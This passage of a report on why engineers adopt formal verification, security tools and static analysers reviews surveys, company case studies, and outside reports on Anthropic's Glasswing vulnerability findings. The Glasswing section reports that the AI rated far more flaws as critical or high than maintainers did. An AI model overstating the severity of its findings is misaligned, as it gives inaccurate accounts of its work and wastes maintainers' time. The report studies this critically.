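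| Brugger and colleagues | 19 of 29 | 13 of 29 called tools immature | 15 of 29 found it hard to communicate with non-experts | 10 of 29 |
| Chiari and colleagues | All 7 found the language difficult | Complex algorithms hard to express | Little disruption outside design | Less effort on finding defects |
| Li and colleagues | No wish to learn annotation languages | Unfamiliar keywords; poor handling of library code | No requirements for single functions | Interest only if the benefit is clear |

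The figures in different rows are not comparable. Garavel and colleagues asked experts to tick answers on a list, which reminds people of problems they might not have mentioned otherwise. Brugger and colleagues counted the problems people brought up in conversation. Ten people mentioned cost, but the other 19 may also have considered it a problem.

Respondents have agreed on these difficulties across three decades, which is good evidence that the difficulties are real. But most respondents had adopted formal methods despite them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that these difficulties distinguish adopters from non-adopters. Suppose 100 companies consider formal verification. Sixty never start because they see no advantage over testing, 30 try it and stop because they cannot write the specifications, and ten continue but complain about slow tools. If surveyed, the ten users would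 rank slow tools as their main difficulty, yet faster tools might not persuade any of the other 90.

The few respondents with little or no experience gave somewhat different answers. In Davis's study, novices were less concerned than experts about tools and more concerned about misconceptions. In the online survey, people who had not practised formal methods put more weight on skills and education than practitioners did, and less on scalability. The BAE team objected to the effort before it had used the tools. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because people mostly learn that a prover is slow or opaque by using one. To find out what stops non-users, researchers would have to recruit companies that considered formal verification and declined.

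### Four kinds of expertise

Engineers most consistently cite a lack of expertise, but formal verification involves several kinds of work, and a team can be good at one and still fail at another.

To write a specification, someone has to decide exactly what the program should do. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees called getting that intent out of a person's head the bottleneck. Five said it is hard to choose how much a specification should require. For the spending-limit function `limit_for`, a specification that requires only that the result be a whole number would be easy to prove but nearly worthless, while a full list of correct limits would take more work to write and keep accurate. Training solves only part of the problem, since a course in logic would not have supplied the BAE team's missing requirements. Of the 29 interviewees, 11 said that verification depends on well-defined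 requirements.

Steering a proof means helping the prover when it cannot find the argument. For a loop, the engineer may have to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. With automatic provers, the engineer may also have to hide facts, because a solver with too many can fail to prove even that one plus one equals two, as one interviewee put it. Twelve of the 29 interviewees named the proof itself among the hardest parts. Eight hoped AI would help with specifications or proofs, and they spoke before Claude produced its proofs for open-source libraries in 2026.

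Many more people need to read results than to produce them. In a Japanese project to develop software for payment chips, 50 to 60 people worked with a formal specification language that none of them knew at the start. Woodcock and colleagues report that the developers considered reading a formal model a substantially different skill from writing one, and thought that neither writing nor validating one took advanced mathematics, although the project did not involve proofs. On a Paris commuter railway, signalling engineers could not follow the formal specification, so the verifiers gave them a description in French. Ten of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees valued counterexamples, concrete cases that break the specification. A manager who cannot follow a proof can still understand a counterexample, such as `limit_for` going wrong at level 4.

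Proofs still need maintenance after the specialists have finished. If a shop adds a fifth customer level, a programmer extends the table in `limit_for` and changes the check to accept levels 0 to 4. The new program is correct, but the proof fails if the specification still allows the function to read only positions 0 to 3. Somebody has to notice that the specification is out of date and correct it. A static analyser doesn't need this correction because it takes the size of the table from the code. Eight of the 29 interviewees also complained of unstable proofs, which may fail for reasons that are harder to understand, such as a small change to a definition elsewhere.

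Twelve interviewees raised proof maintenance, but online survey respondents had rated it the least difficult of the seven obstacles. The survey's scope helps explain the difference. It covered all formal methods, including model checking, which a team can often just rerun, and people who worked with theorem proving were among those who most often rated maintenance as tough. Many of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees preferred to verify code that no longer changes much, but they also found verification easier when it began early in development, while the code is still changing. A team that starts early may have to repair its proofs many times before the first release.

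## Statistical predictors of security tool use

In *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) put the same questions to users and non-users of tools that help developers find and fix vulnerabilities. Most of their examples are static analysers. The strongest predictor of use was having seen what other people do with the tools, closely followed by having superiors who expect developers to use them. Working on software where security matters was a much weaker predictor. That last finding looks fairly solid, but the exact ranking of the predictors doesn't, mainly because of how the researchers recruited respondents.

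### From 42 interviews to 39 statements

Some of the same researchers had already interviewed 42 professional developers about security tools. Every interviewee whose company required the tools used them. Some developers whose software had only trusted users thought security was unimportant and used no tools. Others disliked the time it took to install a tool, or an interface that made simple tasks "a nightmare". Following diffusion theory, the researchers sorted these reasons into four groups: the tool itself, the company or community, how people hear about tools, and the individual developer. But they could not determine from the interviews whether a more usable tool or a company standard would increase adoption more, so they ran a survey.

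Managers or other contacts at 14 companies selected the developers who received the first round of the survey. It had 74 statements to rate on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and each developer saw only about half of them. A separate question asked how often respondents used security tools. The possible answers were that they usually used them (or the tools automatically analysed their code), used them only occasionally or for specific tasks, or never or almost never used them.

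Two-thirds of first-round respondents answered "never". To get more users, the researchers recruited the second round from five mailing lists for users of security tools and offered gift cards. Many responses seemed to come from automated programs, so the researchers discarded all 313 that took less than five minutes, which left 61.

| | Usually | Occasionally | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: 14 companies | 16 | 48 | 130 |
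| Round two: 5 mailing lists | 46 | 13 | 2 |

Between the rounds, the researchers tested 70 of the statements and kept the 39 whose ratings correlated with use, after correcting for multiple tests. The second round included only those 39. They pooled both rounds and fitted a logistic regression for each statement to estimate how the odds of use changed with each step of agreement. They counted occasional users as adopters, and about half of the 123 adopters did not use the tools regularly.

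All 39 statements predicted use in the pooled data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had chosen the statements because they correlated with use in the first round, and the pooled data included that round's answers.

### How large the differences are

| Statement | Odds ratio alone | r² | Odds ratio in combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have seen what others do using security tools | 4.46 | 0.35 | 3.69 |
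| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 | 0.36 | Dropped |
| They are, or would be, cost-effective | 3.95 | 0.20 | Dropped |
| I actively seek out information about them | 3.70 | 0.29 | 2.37 |
| They make, or would make, my job easier | 3.62 | 0.25 | 2.91 |
| I know how to try them out satisfactorily | 3.18 | 0.24 | Dropped |
| They analyse my software when it is built or tested | 2.97 | 0.27 | 2.67 |
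| My organisation often holds training on software security | 2.64 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| I often learn about them from managers | 2.41 | 0.19 | 1.86 |
| They present their analyses understandably | 1.96 | 0.05 | Dropped |
| I work on software for which security is very important | 1.49 | 0.05 | Dropped |

A developer with a 30% chance of using security tools has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. For a developer who agrees one step more strongly with the first statement, the odds are 4.46 times as high, or 1.91, which is a chance of about 66%. One step more agreement with the last statement corresponds to odds of only 0.64, or a chance of about 39%, and two steps to a chance of about 49%. These are comparisons between people, so the 66% is not a forecast of what would happen if a manager arranged a demonstration.

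The gap between 4.46 and 4.37 is too small to be meaningful with about 140 answers per statement. One step of agreement may also mean more on some statements than on others, depending on how widely the answers spread. As a second measure, the r² column shows how well each statement alone accounts for who uses the tools. By that measure, superiors' expectations come first, and cost-effectiveness falls from third place to eleventh. Concern about security is near the bottom on both measures. Witschey and colleagues infer that making developers more security-conscious may increase adoption less than other approaches would.

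Many of the predictors overlap. For example, a company whose managers expect people to use security tools probably also trains them to do so. The researchers therefore put all 39 statements into one model, along with each person's role and experience, and removed variables one at a time as long as this improved the model. Twelve statements remained, of which seven were statistically significant. The table shows the six that were positively associated with use.

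The seventh was "It is easy for me to observe others using security tools in my organization". Alone it had an odds ratio of 3.36, but in the combined model the ratio was 0.34, which would mean that easy observation makes tool use less likely. This may be an artefact. The model needed everybody's answer to every statement, but for most statements more than 40% of the answers were missing, so the researchers filled each gap with the median answer. When they refitted the model with only the two statements about observing others and no filled-in answers, the negative effect shrank and was no longer significant.

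Superiors' expectations dropped out of the combined model, but this is poor evidence that superiors don't matter, because two predictors that stayed in, learning about tools from managers and automatic analysis during builds, probably reflect company policy. Automatic analysis is also a dubious predictor. The question about use counted anyone whose code the tools automatically analysed as a frequent user, so reporting automatic analysis during builds is nearly the same as reporting frequent use.

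The researchers tested the combined model by repeatedly refitting it on nine-tenths of the data and predicting the rest. On average, 79.4% of the people it classified as users were users, and it correctly identified 73.4% of all users. About half the respondents were users, so this is well above chance. But the researchers had chosen the statements using the full data, so the model would probably do worse on new people.

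### Why the ranking is uncertain

Of the 132 non-users, 130 came from the companies, while nearly half of the users came from the mailing lists. Only half of the first-round participants saw a typical statement, so mailing-list members probably made up around two-thirds of the users who saw it. Any difference between mailing-list members and employees picked by a manager can therefore look like a predictor of use.

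Pooling survey groups can make agreement with a statement appear to predict security tool use even when the two are unrelated within each group. Suppose 30 of 90 company employees use security tools, as do all 60 members of a mailing list, and 30% of the employees and 60% of the list members agree with a statement, regardless of tool use. In the pooled data, 45 of the 90 users agree (9 employees and 36 list members), compared with 18 of the 60 non-users. The odds ratio is (45/45) / (18/42), or about 2.3. Many of the 39 statements had an odds ratio below that.

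The problem is worst for some of the highest-ranked statements. People on a mailing list about a security tool have very likely seen what others do with such tools, and joining the list is a way of seeking information. Witschey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences between the samples. However, all 39 statements already correlated with use in the first round, so the mailing lists cannot have created every association. They may well have changed the sizes of the associations, and therefore the ranking.

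Two predictors are hard to explain as causes of adoption. People were more likely to use security tools if they agreed that the tools are internally complex (1.88) or that security is best emphasised in end-stage testing (1.67), which is close to the opposite of what security specialists recommend. Users may have been more inclined to agree with statements, or the two samples may have differed. A tendency to agree is not the whole explanation, since users were less likely to agree that security tools are "not very visible" in their organisation (0.57). The complexity result may also have arisen because people learn how complicated a tool is by using it.

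That explanation applies to other predictors too. Users rated the cost-effectiveness of tools they knew, while non-users guessed. A developer who starts using an analyser for some other reason may come to think it worthwhile, and will also notice colleagues who use it. The explanation applies somewhat less to superiors' expectations, because one developer's habits seldom determine what a manager expects. However, a manager may come to expect whatever most of the team already does.

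### Interviews about security practices

Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies about what makes developers adopt security practices, a broader category than tools. They found 33 drivers of adoption. All 28 interviewees mentioned how people around them regard security, and one engineer said, "if nobody else takes it seriously, I'll never take it seriously". Twenty-seven mentioned whether the organisation promotes or mandates security, and 27 mentioned the effort of learning or applying it. Only six, all engineers, mentioned the usability and accuracy of tools.

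This fits the survey's emphasis on peers and superiors, but the count of 28 out of 28 may partly reflect the researchers' planned questions about social influences and how each person's adoption affected others. The engineers were also the researchers' industry contacts.

Awareness of risks came up in 26 of the interviews, but this is compatible with the weak effect of security concern in the survey. If nearly all developers know about the risks, they may sincerely give them as a reason for adopting security practices, but awareness will be a weak predictor of who adopts them. Larios-Vargas and colleagues did not compare adopters with non-adopters, so their counts cannot show which drivers distinguish the two groups.

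### Evidence on peers from logs and experiments

Usage logs avoid some of the survey's problems because they record what people did and when. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* used them to follow Microsoft engineers who could have tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent, in early 2026. The researchers measured how many of an engineer's colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days, then whether the engineer tried it that week. They compared engineers in the same week and broad division. The strongest predictor was use among engineers who shared a manager's manager. When more than a quarter of these colleagues had used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it for the first time were 3.16 times as high as when none had. The corresponding figure for colleagues who regularly reviewed the engineer's code was 1.54.

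Because colleagues' use came first, the engineer's own use can't explain it. But similar engineers tend to work together, and a department may start a project that suits the tool, so the study can't show how much of the association is due to influence. Colleagues' use was also a weaker predictor of continued use, which the researchers defined as activity on at least five of the first 14 days. The odds ratio for continued use was 1.66 for colleagues under the same manager's manager. Copilot CLI also helps its user directly and immediately, unlike most preventive methods.

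Experiments come closer to isolating influence, though they have tested weaker forms of it than working beside a user. *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof* (Das, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the Facebook experiment, announcements that mentioned the number of friends using security features led 37% more viewers to explore them. Adoption rose only because more people explored the features. Among those who did, the share who adopted them was the same whether or not the announcement mentioned friends. Friends' example seems to have drawn attention to the features but done little to persuade people who were already considering them.

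Popularity among strangers may do little to make developers adopt a tool. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked acquaintances to give them stars, which are public marks of approval on GitHub. They also bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of these packages. Over the following months, the starred packages were downloaded no more than the others. In a second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, which inflated the public count, and again found no increase in other people's downloads. Both interventions were small, and the experiments could rule out only large effects. Shen and Sood suggest that developers discount stars because anyone can buy them, and that choosing a bad package causes enough trouble that developers examine the package itself.

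The survey statement that best predicted tool use was about having seen what others do with a tool, whereas a star does not show what a package is like to use. Emerson Murphy-Hill, a co-author of the survey, told Dark Reading (*What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools*, 2015) that watching a colleague use a tool in real work is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by randomly assigning some developers to work beside someone who uses the tool.

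### Managers

Murphy-Hill also told Dark Reading that he had expected management to matter less, because developers are fairly independent. In the first round of the survey, respondents trusted information about tools from managers as much as information from other developers. But managers had helped distribute the survey in that round, so people on good terms with them may have been more likely to respond. In the Microsoft logs, the odds of trying Copilot CLI were 82% higher for engineers whose direct manager used it, but the odds of continuing to use it were only 22% higher.

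Other evidence on managers is mixed. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of generative AI tools, cites earlier work by Russo that found limited support for an effect of organisational encouragement. The 2025 paper suggests that a survey question about management support may miss much of what a team or company does. It interviewed pairs of developers from the same team, one of whom used the tools much more than the other, so team-wide policy cannot easily explain the difference between them.

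Encouragement is also weaker than a requirement. Witschey and colleagues contrast developers' full compliance in the 42 interviews with hospitals, where staff often get round rules that require them to scan barcodes on patients and drugs. They think developers comply because they find the tools useful. Developers may also comply because they have little opportunity to avoid an analyser that runs in the build system, whereas a nurse has to scan each barcode by hand.

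### Ease of trial

In the survey, knowing how to try out a security tool had an odds ratio of 3.18 for tool use, but people who already use a tool naturally know how to try it. Having permission to try one for long enough had an odds ratio of 2.77 on its own and 1.76 in the combined model, where it was no longer statistically significant.

Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?*, provide some evidence from behaviour. Volunteers at Google posted one-page software development newsletters in the toilets, and the researchers examined logs for 12 tools that the newsletters had advertised. They used each tool's earlier use, and the use of other tools, to predict its use without the newsletter. In the three weeks after the newsletter, use of 11 of the 12 tools was significantly above the prediction. The increase ranged from about one extra daily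 user to 264.

In a newsletter about the tool with the smallest increase, a developer blamed the effort needed to try it. People had to collect a lot of information to find out whether the tool would help them, and then had to configure it. The people behind another tool also blamed slow set-up for its limited use, although its daily users had risen by 58%. Both explanations were given after the fact by people with an interest in their own tools, and the researchers did not separately vary how easy the tools were to try.

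Even when a tool is easy to try, developers may not go on to use it regularly. Of the Google tools that grew quickly at first, three meant for daily work kept their new users, but three others lost many of theirs, probably because developers needed those tools only occasionally. In Microsoft's logs, engineers who had used Copilot most in their code editors had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than engineers who had never used Copilot in an editor. But the heavy users were somewhat less likely than the others to keep using the command-line version, perhaps because they already had a tool they liked.

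## Static analysis inside companies: when warnings get fixed

A team can run a static analyser every night without fixing the problems it reports. Surveys of tool use mostly don't record whether warnings get fixed, but several companies have described what their developers did with them. At Facebook, developers ignored almost all the warnings they received as a separate list but fixed over 70% of those they received during code review, when colleagues check a proposed change before it enters the shared code.

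### What developers say

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but 19 said that the tools did not explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Seventeen complained about how hard it was to customise a tool, 15 about how it fitted into their work, and 14 about its output, including false positives and very long lists of warnings. One of them remembered the results of FindBugs, a popular analyser for Java, as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Some thought false positives would be tolerable if the tool presented its results better.

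The researchers also watched most participants use an analyser. Four said it was painful to leave the screen where they edited code to see the full list of warnings. However, some participants were working on unfamiliar code, and the study did not test whether removing an annoyance led anyone to fix more faults. All the participants had already used analysers, just as most of the engineers surveyed about formal methods had already used those methods.

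### Correct warnings that customers rejected

Coverity is a commercial analyser that grew out of a university research project and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes the trials before a sale, in which an engineer ran the tool on the customer's code and presented the results soon afterwards. Developers sometimes rejected warnings that were plainly correct. One insisted, wrongly, that the C standard "lets you write 1 past the end of the array". Others agreed that a fault would crash the program but were unconcerned, because a customer would call if that happened.

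More often, developers called a warning false because they didn't understand it. They then trusted the tool less and were quicker to dismiss the next complicated warning. Bessey and colleagues found that this loss of trust started easily once more than 30% of warnings were false, though correct warnings could also cause it. The company dropped some checks because their results were too hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, though they were not too hard to find. The sales team also learned to invite more people to the results meeting, since a respected colleague could often persuade a doubter when the vendor could not.

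Customers also resisted upgrades because newer versions could report more errors. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool reported about 2,400 errors, and developers fixed about half of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the new total seemed to undo his team's work and partly because the old version had missed so many errors. Managers whose bonuses depend on a falling count have a reason not to upgrade, and some companies never did. Coverity tried to change no more than 5% of the reported faults from one release to the next, which ruled out whole classes of improvements to the analysis.

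Bessey and colleagues describe these incidents but don't count them. Still, a vendor has little reason to exaggerate how much its customers disliked its upgrades.

### Lists and review comments

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of Google engineers' daily work. In 2006 the tool began running every night over all of Google's code and posting its findings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. A small team then sorted new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a company-wide week reviewing warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but Google's engineers fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Lack of attention cannot be the main explanation,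 since engineers had looked at all 3,954. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

In the third attempt, the warnings appeared as comments during code review. Google abandoned this system in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Engineers had lost confidence in the system because too many comments seemed useless. Each engineer could also filter the warnings, so people working on the same code saw different ones, and a fault that one engineer fixed could return with a colleague's next change. Most of the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed had wanted more customisation. It seems a feature that individual developers ask for can still reduce a team's use of a tool. Google's later system allows settings only for a whole project.

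Facebook's analyser, Infer, traces possible faults through several functions and files. At first it ran once a night on the whole Android app. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Infer team picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to resolve it. Developers acted on almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the tool's warnings were false. The team then set Infer to comment on changes during code review, and the share of issues that developers fixed rose to over 70%. When Facebook made Infer open source, it put the figure at around 80%.

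Even with so few issues in the first group, this difference is far too large to be chance. But the move to code review changed which faults developers saw as well as when they saw them. The nightly run covered the entire app, including old code, while the review comments normally covered only faults introduced by the change under review. Old faults tend to be less serious, because testing and use have already exposed many of the bad ones. At Google, engineers who had just run into one of the analyser's errors while compiling considered 74% of such issues real problems, compared with 21% among engineers who had received a fix for the same kind of problem in existing code. Part of Facebook's improvement therefore probably came from showing developers more important faults.

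Lists of warnings can also work if reading them is somebody's job. Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, gives security engineers every alarm it raises in the website's existing code, which they can search and filter. Only about a third of its alarm categories also run on new changes. Alarms from the clearest categories go straight to the author of the change as comments, and the rest go first to a security engineer on duty. Facebook could keep its noisier checks because only specialists had to deal with them. In one six-month period, this arrangement caught 211 severe issues in new changes and 122 in existing code.

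Developers may also act on difficult warnings if they already face the problem. For years, Coverity had given up on warnings about concurrency errors. But engineers on Facebook's Android app asked for a check for these errors because they were about to let parts of the app run at the same time. Developers fixed roughly half of the issues it reported, with more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

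### Effective false positives

Google now judges a warning by what developers do about it. Sadowski and colleagues call an issue an effective false positive if developers saw it and took no positive action. Suppose an analyser warns about the bad table access in `limit_for`, but the rest of the program only passes levels 0 to 3. The warning is a false positive in the ordinary sense, but it is not an effective false positive if the developer corrects the check anyway. If some callers do pass level 4 and the developer ignores the warning because the message is confusing, the warning is an effective false positive even though the fault is real.

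Tricorder, Google's platform for showing analysis results, uses a version of this measure to decide which analysers to keep. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on a warning, and either they or the developer who wrote the change can click "Not useful". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, the Tricorder team turns the analyser off until its developers improve it. The article's first author chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, though other companies have settled on similar figures. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" received about 250 clicks a day. These numbers probably make the warnings look better than they are, because they leave out developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything.

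The measure has the advantage of making the tool team responsible for badly worded warnings. One Google check warned programmers when they passed too many values to a function that fills in placeholders in a text. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the programmers had used types of placeholder that the function didn't accept. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say which type the function accepted.

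The measure also has a serious weakness, because it combines false warnings with correct warnings that nobody acts on. *Predicting Accurate and Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*, by Ruthruff, Penix and colleagues, had treated these as two separate challenges. A more precise analysis can reduce false warnings, but a correct warning may need a clearer explanation or an easier repair. Developers can also be wrong to do nothing. The Coverity customer who believed he could write past the end of an array dismissed a correct warning, and the measure would have counted that against the check. And if a fault mainly harms outsiders, the developer may understand the warning and still have little reason to act, so a low rate of action would be poor evidence that the warning was unimportant.

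### From a warning to a repair

The accounts from the three companies suggest that several things have to go right before a warning leads to a repair:

1. The warning reaches someone who can deal with it. Facebook's developers pointed out that the person who caused an old fault may have left the company, and that even someone who knows the code may now be working on something else. A comment on a new change goes to the person who wrote it.
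2. It arrives while that person is still thinking about the code. Otherwise they have to put aside their current task and recall the old one. Infer's developers aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per change, because after an hour or more the review might be over.
3. The developer understands the warning and believes it.
4. The repair is cheap. A change that is still under review needs no new release. Tricorder can also suggest the corrected code, and in 2018 authors accepted about 3,000 such suggestions a day. By contrast, many of Coverity's customers left old faults alone because any change to code that had worked for years might break something.
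5. The tool team removes checks that waste people's time, so that developers continue to read the rest.

A tool that finds fewer faults can therefore lead to more repairs. The counts in this table are invented:

| | Nightly list with all checks | Review comments without the noisy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,000 | 220 |
| Real faults among them | 600 | 200 |
| Share of warnings that developers read | 10% | 90% |
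| Real faults they read about | 60 | 180 |
| Share of these that they repair | 50% | 80% |
| Repairs | 30 | 144 |

The second arrangement reports a third as many real faults but produces almost five times as many repairs. It also leaves 400 real faults unreported, which could outweigh the extra repairs if a few of them are severe. Removing the noisy checks is worthwhile only if the noise stops developers from reading warnings. Suppose the team moved all the checks into code review, and developers still repaired 80% of the real faults they read about. If they kept reading 30% of the warnings, they would make 600 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 144 repairs, the same number as in the second arrangement. If they read more than that, keeping the noisy checks would be better.

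### Companies with their own tool teams

The people who published these results had built the tools, and none of the companies randomly assigned developers or warnings to different arrangements. Facebook compared results before and after a change. A better test would have randomly sent half of the new warnings as review comments and the other half as a list the next morning, so that the two groups contained similar faults.

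Facebook and Google also have central tool teams with powers that most companies could not easily give anyone. Google keeps nearly all its code in one place, and its engineers share the same build and review systems. Its tool teams found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so they turned selected checks into errors that stop the program from compiling. Before doing so, they prepared fixes for every existing instance across the company and sent them to the engineers responsible. Among engineers who received a fix and answered a survey, 57% were happy to get it, 41% were neutral, and 2% responded negatively. A small company with a commercial analyser and ten years of old code would have to fix the existing instances itself or leave the check as a warning.

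Google's managers do not usually require engineers to use static analysis, so managers' expectations can't explain much of its use there. Engineers do have little choice about checks that stop a program from compiling.

Fix rates are also a poor measure of how much harm the repairs prevented. Facebook counts any change that makes a warning disappear as acting on it. A more informative result is that Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs Facebook found, more than either manual security reviews or outsiders' reports.

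### When AI finds flaws in other people's code

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws that its models find in open-source software to the maintainers. Anthropic doesn't control that code, and the maintainers didn't choose the tool.

Anthropic has reported far more flaws than maintainers have fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a count by the security company VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In early November, the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows more repairs, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported in 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison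 of the two counts, explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, but only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share repaired is about 4% by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's. The dashboard's definition is more relevant here, though Anthropic may not know about every patch.

Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic warns that patches take a long time, but delay probably doesn't explain all of the missing patches. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of that 60% may have been duplicates, since Anthropic later stopped counting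 many reports for that reason (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

The reports lack most of the features that helped at Facebook and Google. They usually arrive long after somebody wrote the code, and the maintainer has to work out whether each one is real, how serious it is and how to fix it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the AI's findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, so a finding that Anthropic counts as a true positive can still be an effective false positive for the maintainer. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports without this outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything.

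Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience than the 94.2% suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still to assess. This is one project, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has been critical of Glasswing from early on. But the AI seems to overstate how serious its findings are. KIberblick cites an analysis, also quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

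KIberblick runs a much smaller AI-assisted search and says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. It attributes its higher fix rate to checking every finding before reporting it and supplying reproducible evidence. The number of reports per project doesn't obviously explain the gap, since KIberblick sent an average of eight and Anthropic between seven and eight. But KIberblick chose its own projects and counted the fixes itself, and its flaws may have been easier to repair.

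Anthropic has had more success with code it controls. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though the fix rate can't be calculated without knowing how many issues it found. A company can tell its own engineers to make repairs, but it can only ask outside maintainers. In August, the technology site TNW (2026) reported that Anthropic was putting $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching. If the credits are for using AI models, they may make patches cheaper to write, but maintainers will still need time to review them.

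## Formal verification projects: what they cost and what they delivered

In 2009, a research group and a team at Intel each described a proof that had taken about 20 person-years. The research group had verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and the Intel team had verified the part of a new processor that does the calculations. Intel has done the same kind of work on nearly all its later processors in that family, while seL4 is still mainly cited as an example of what researchers can achieve with enough time. Effort alone therefore doesn't explain which kinds of verification a company will pay for.

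### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which program runs. The seL4 team proved that their C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a few unproved parts work correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The rest run when the machine starts.

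The proof is about 200,000 lines long. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and documentation. The team attributed about 20 of these to the proof and only 2.2 to designing and writing the kernel. But nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years.

Before the main work on proving the kernel's C code began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. This is a weak comparison with testing, because the kernel had not been through a commercial test programme. Good tests would also probably have caught many of the defects, since most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification and similar mistakes.

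The work required for later changes varied widely. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites another change that took about a person-year to re-verify. That change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof.

### Intel: proof in place of some testing

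Intel's project covered the execution cluster of the Core i7, which carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic operation. The engineers could not test every input, since a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. They instead used symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on symbols rather than particular zeros and ones, so one run covers many inputs.

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that five to eight people worked on the proof at any time, about the same size as an ordinary testing team for such a component, or slightly larger. Intel kept the early basic tests and some stress tests but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list the interesting situations and generate random inputs until each has occurred.

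Three bugs in the cluster got through to the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster. Tests of the full chip caught two more that the proof had missed. Of these five, three came from incorrect specifications and two from proof work not finished in time. The comparison with other clusters is encouraging but not quite fair, because calculation suits this kind of proof unusually well and Intel had been verifying parts of the cluster for several chip generations.

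Kaivola and colleagues also explain why proof often looks like a bad investment when a company adds it to existing tests. Good tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit, so a little proof finds nothing new, and a thorough proof finds only a few rare faults at great expense. Proving part of a component doesn't save much testing either. Test engineers cover every situation they can think of in order to reach some they haven't thought of, so they still have to cover the proved part. Intel saved on testing only because the proof replaced most of it for a whole cluster.

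According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), formal verification of execution engines had been standard in nearly all Intel Core projects for two decades. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace the company's focus on verifying arithmetic to the 1994 Pentium division fault. Each project also reduced the work needed for the next, because engineers could reuse specifications, code and known strategies for difficult operations.

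### Amazon: checking designs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began using TLA+ in 2011. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's design and the properties it must have. A model checker then looks for a sequence of events that violates a property, usually in a small version of the system. This is a much smaller task than proving that code is correct.

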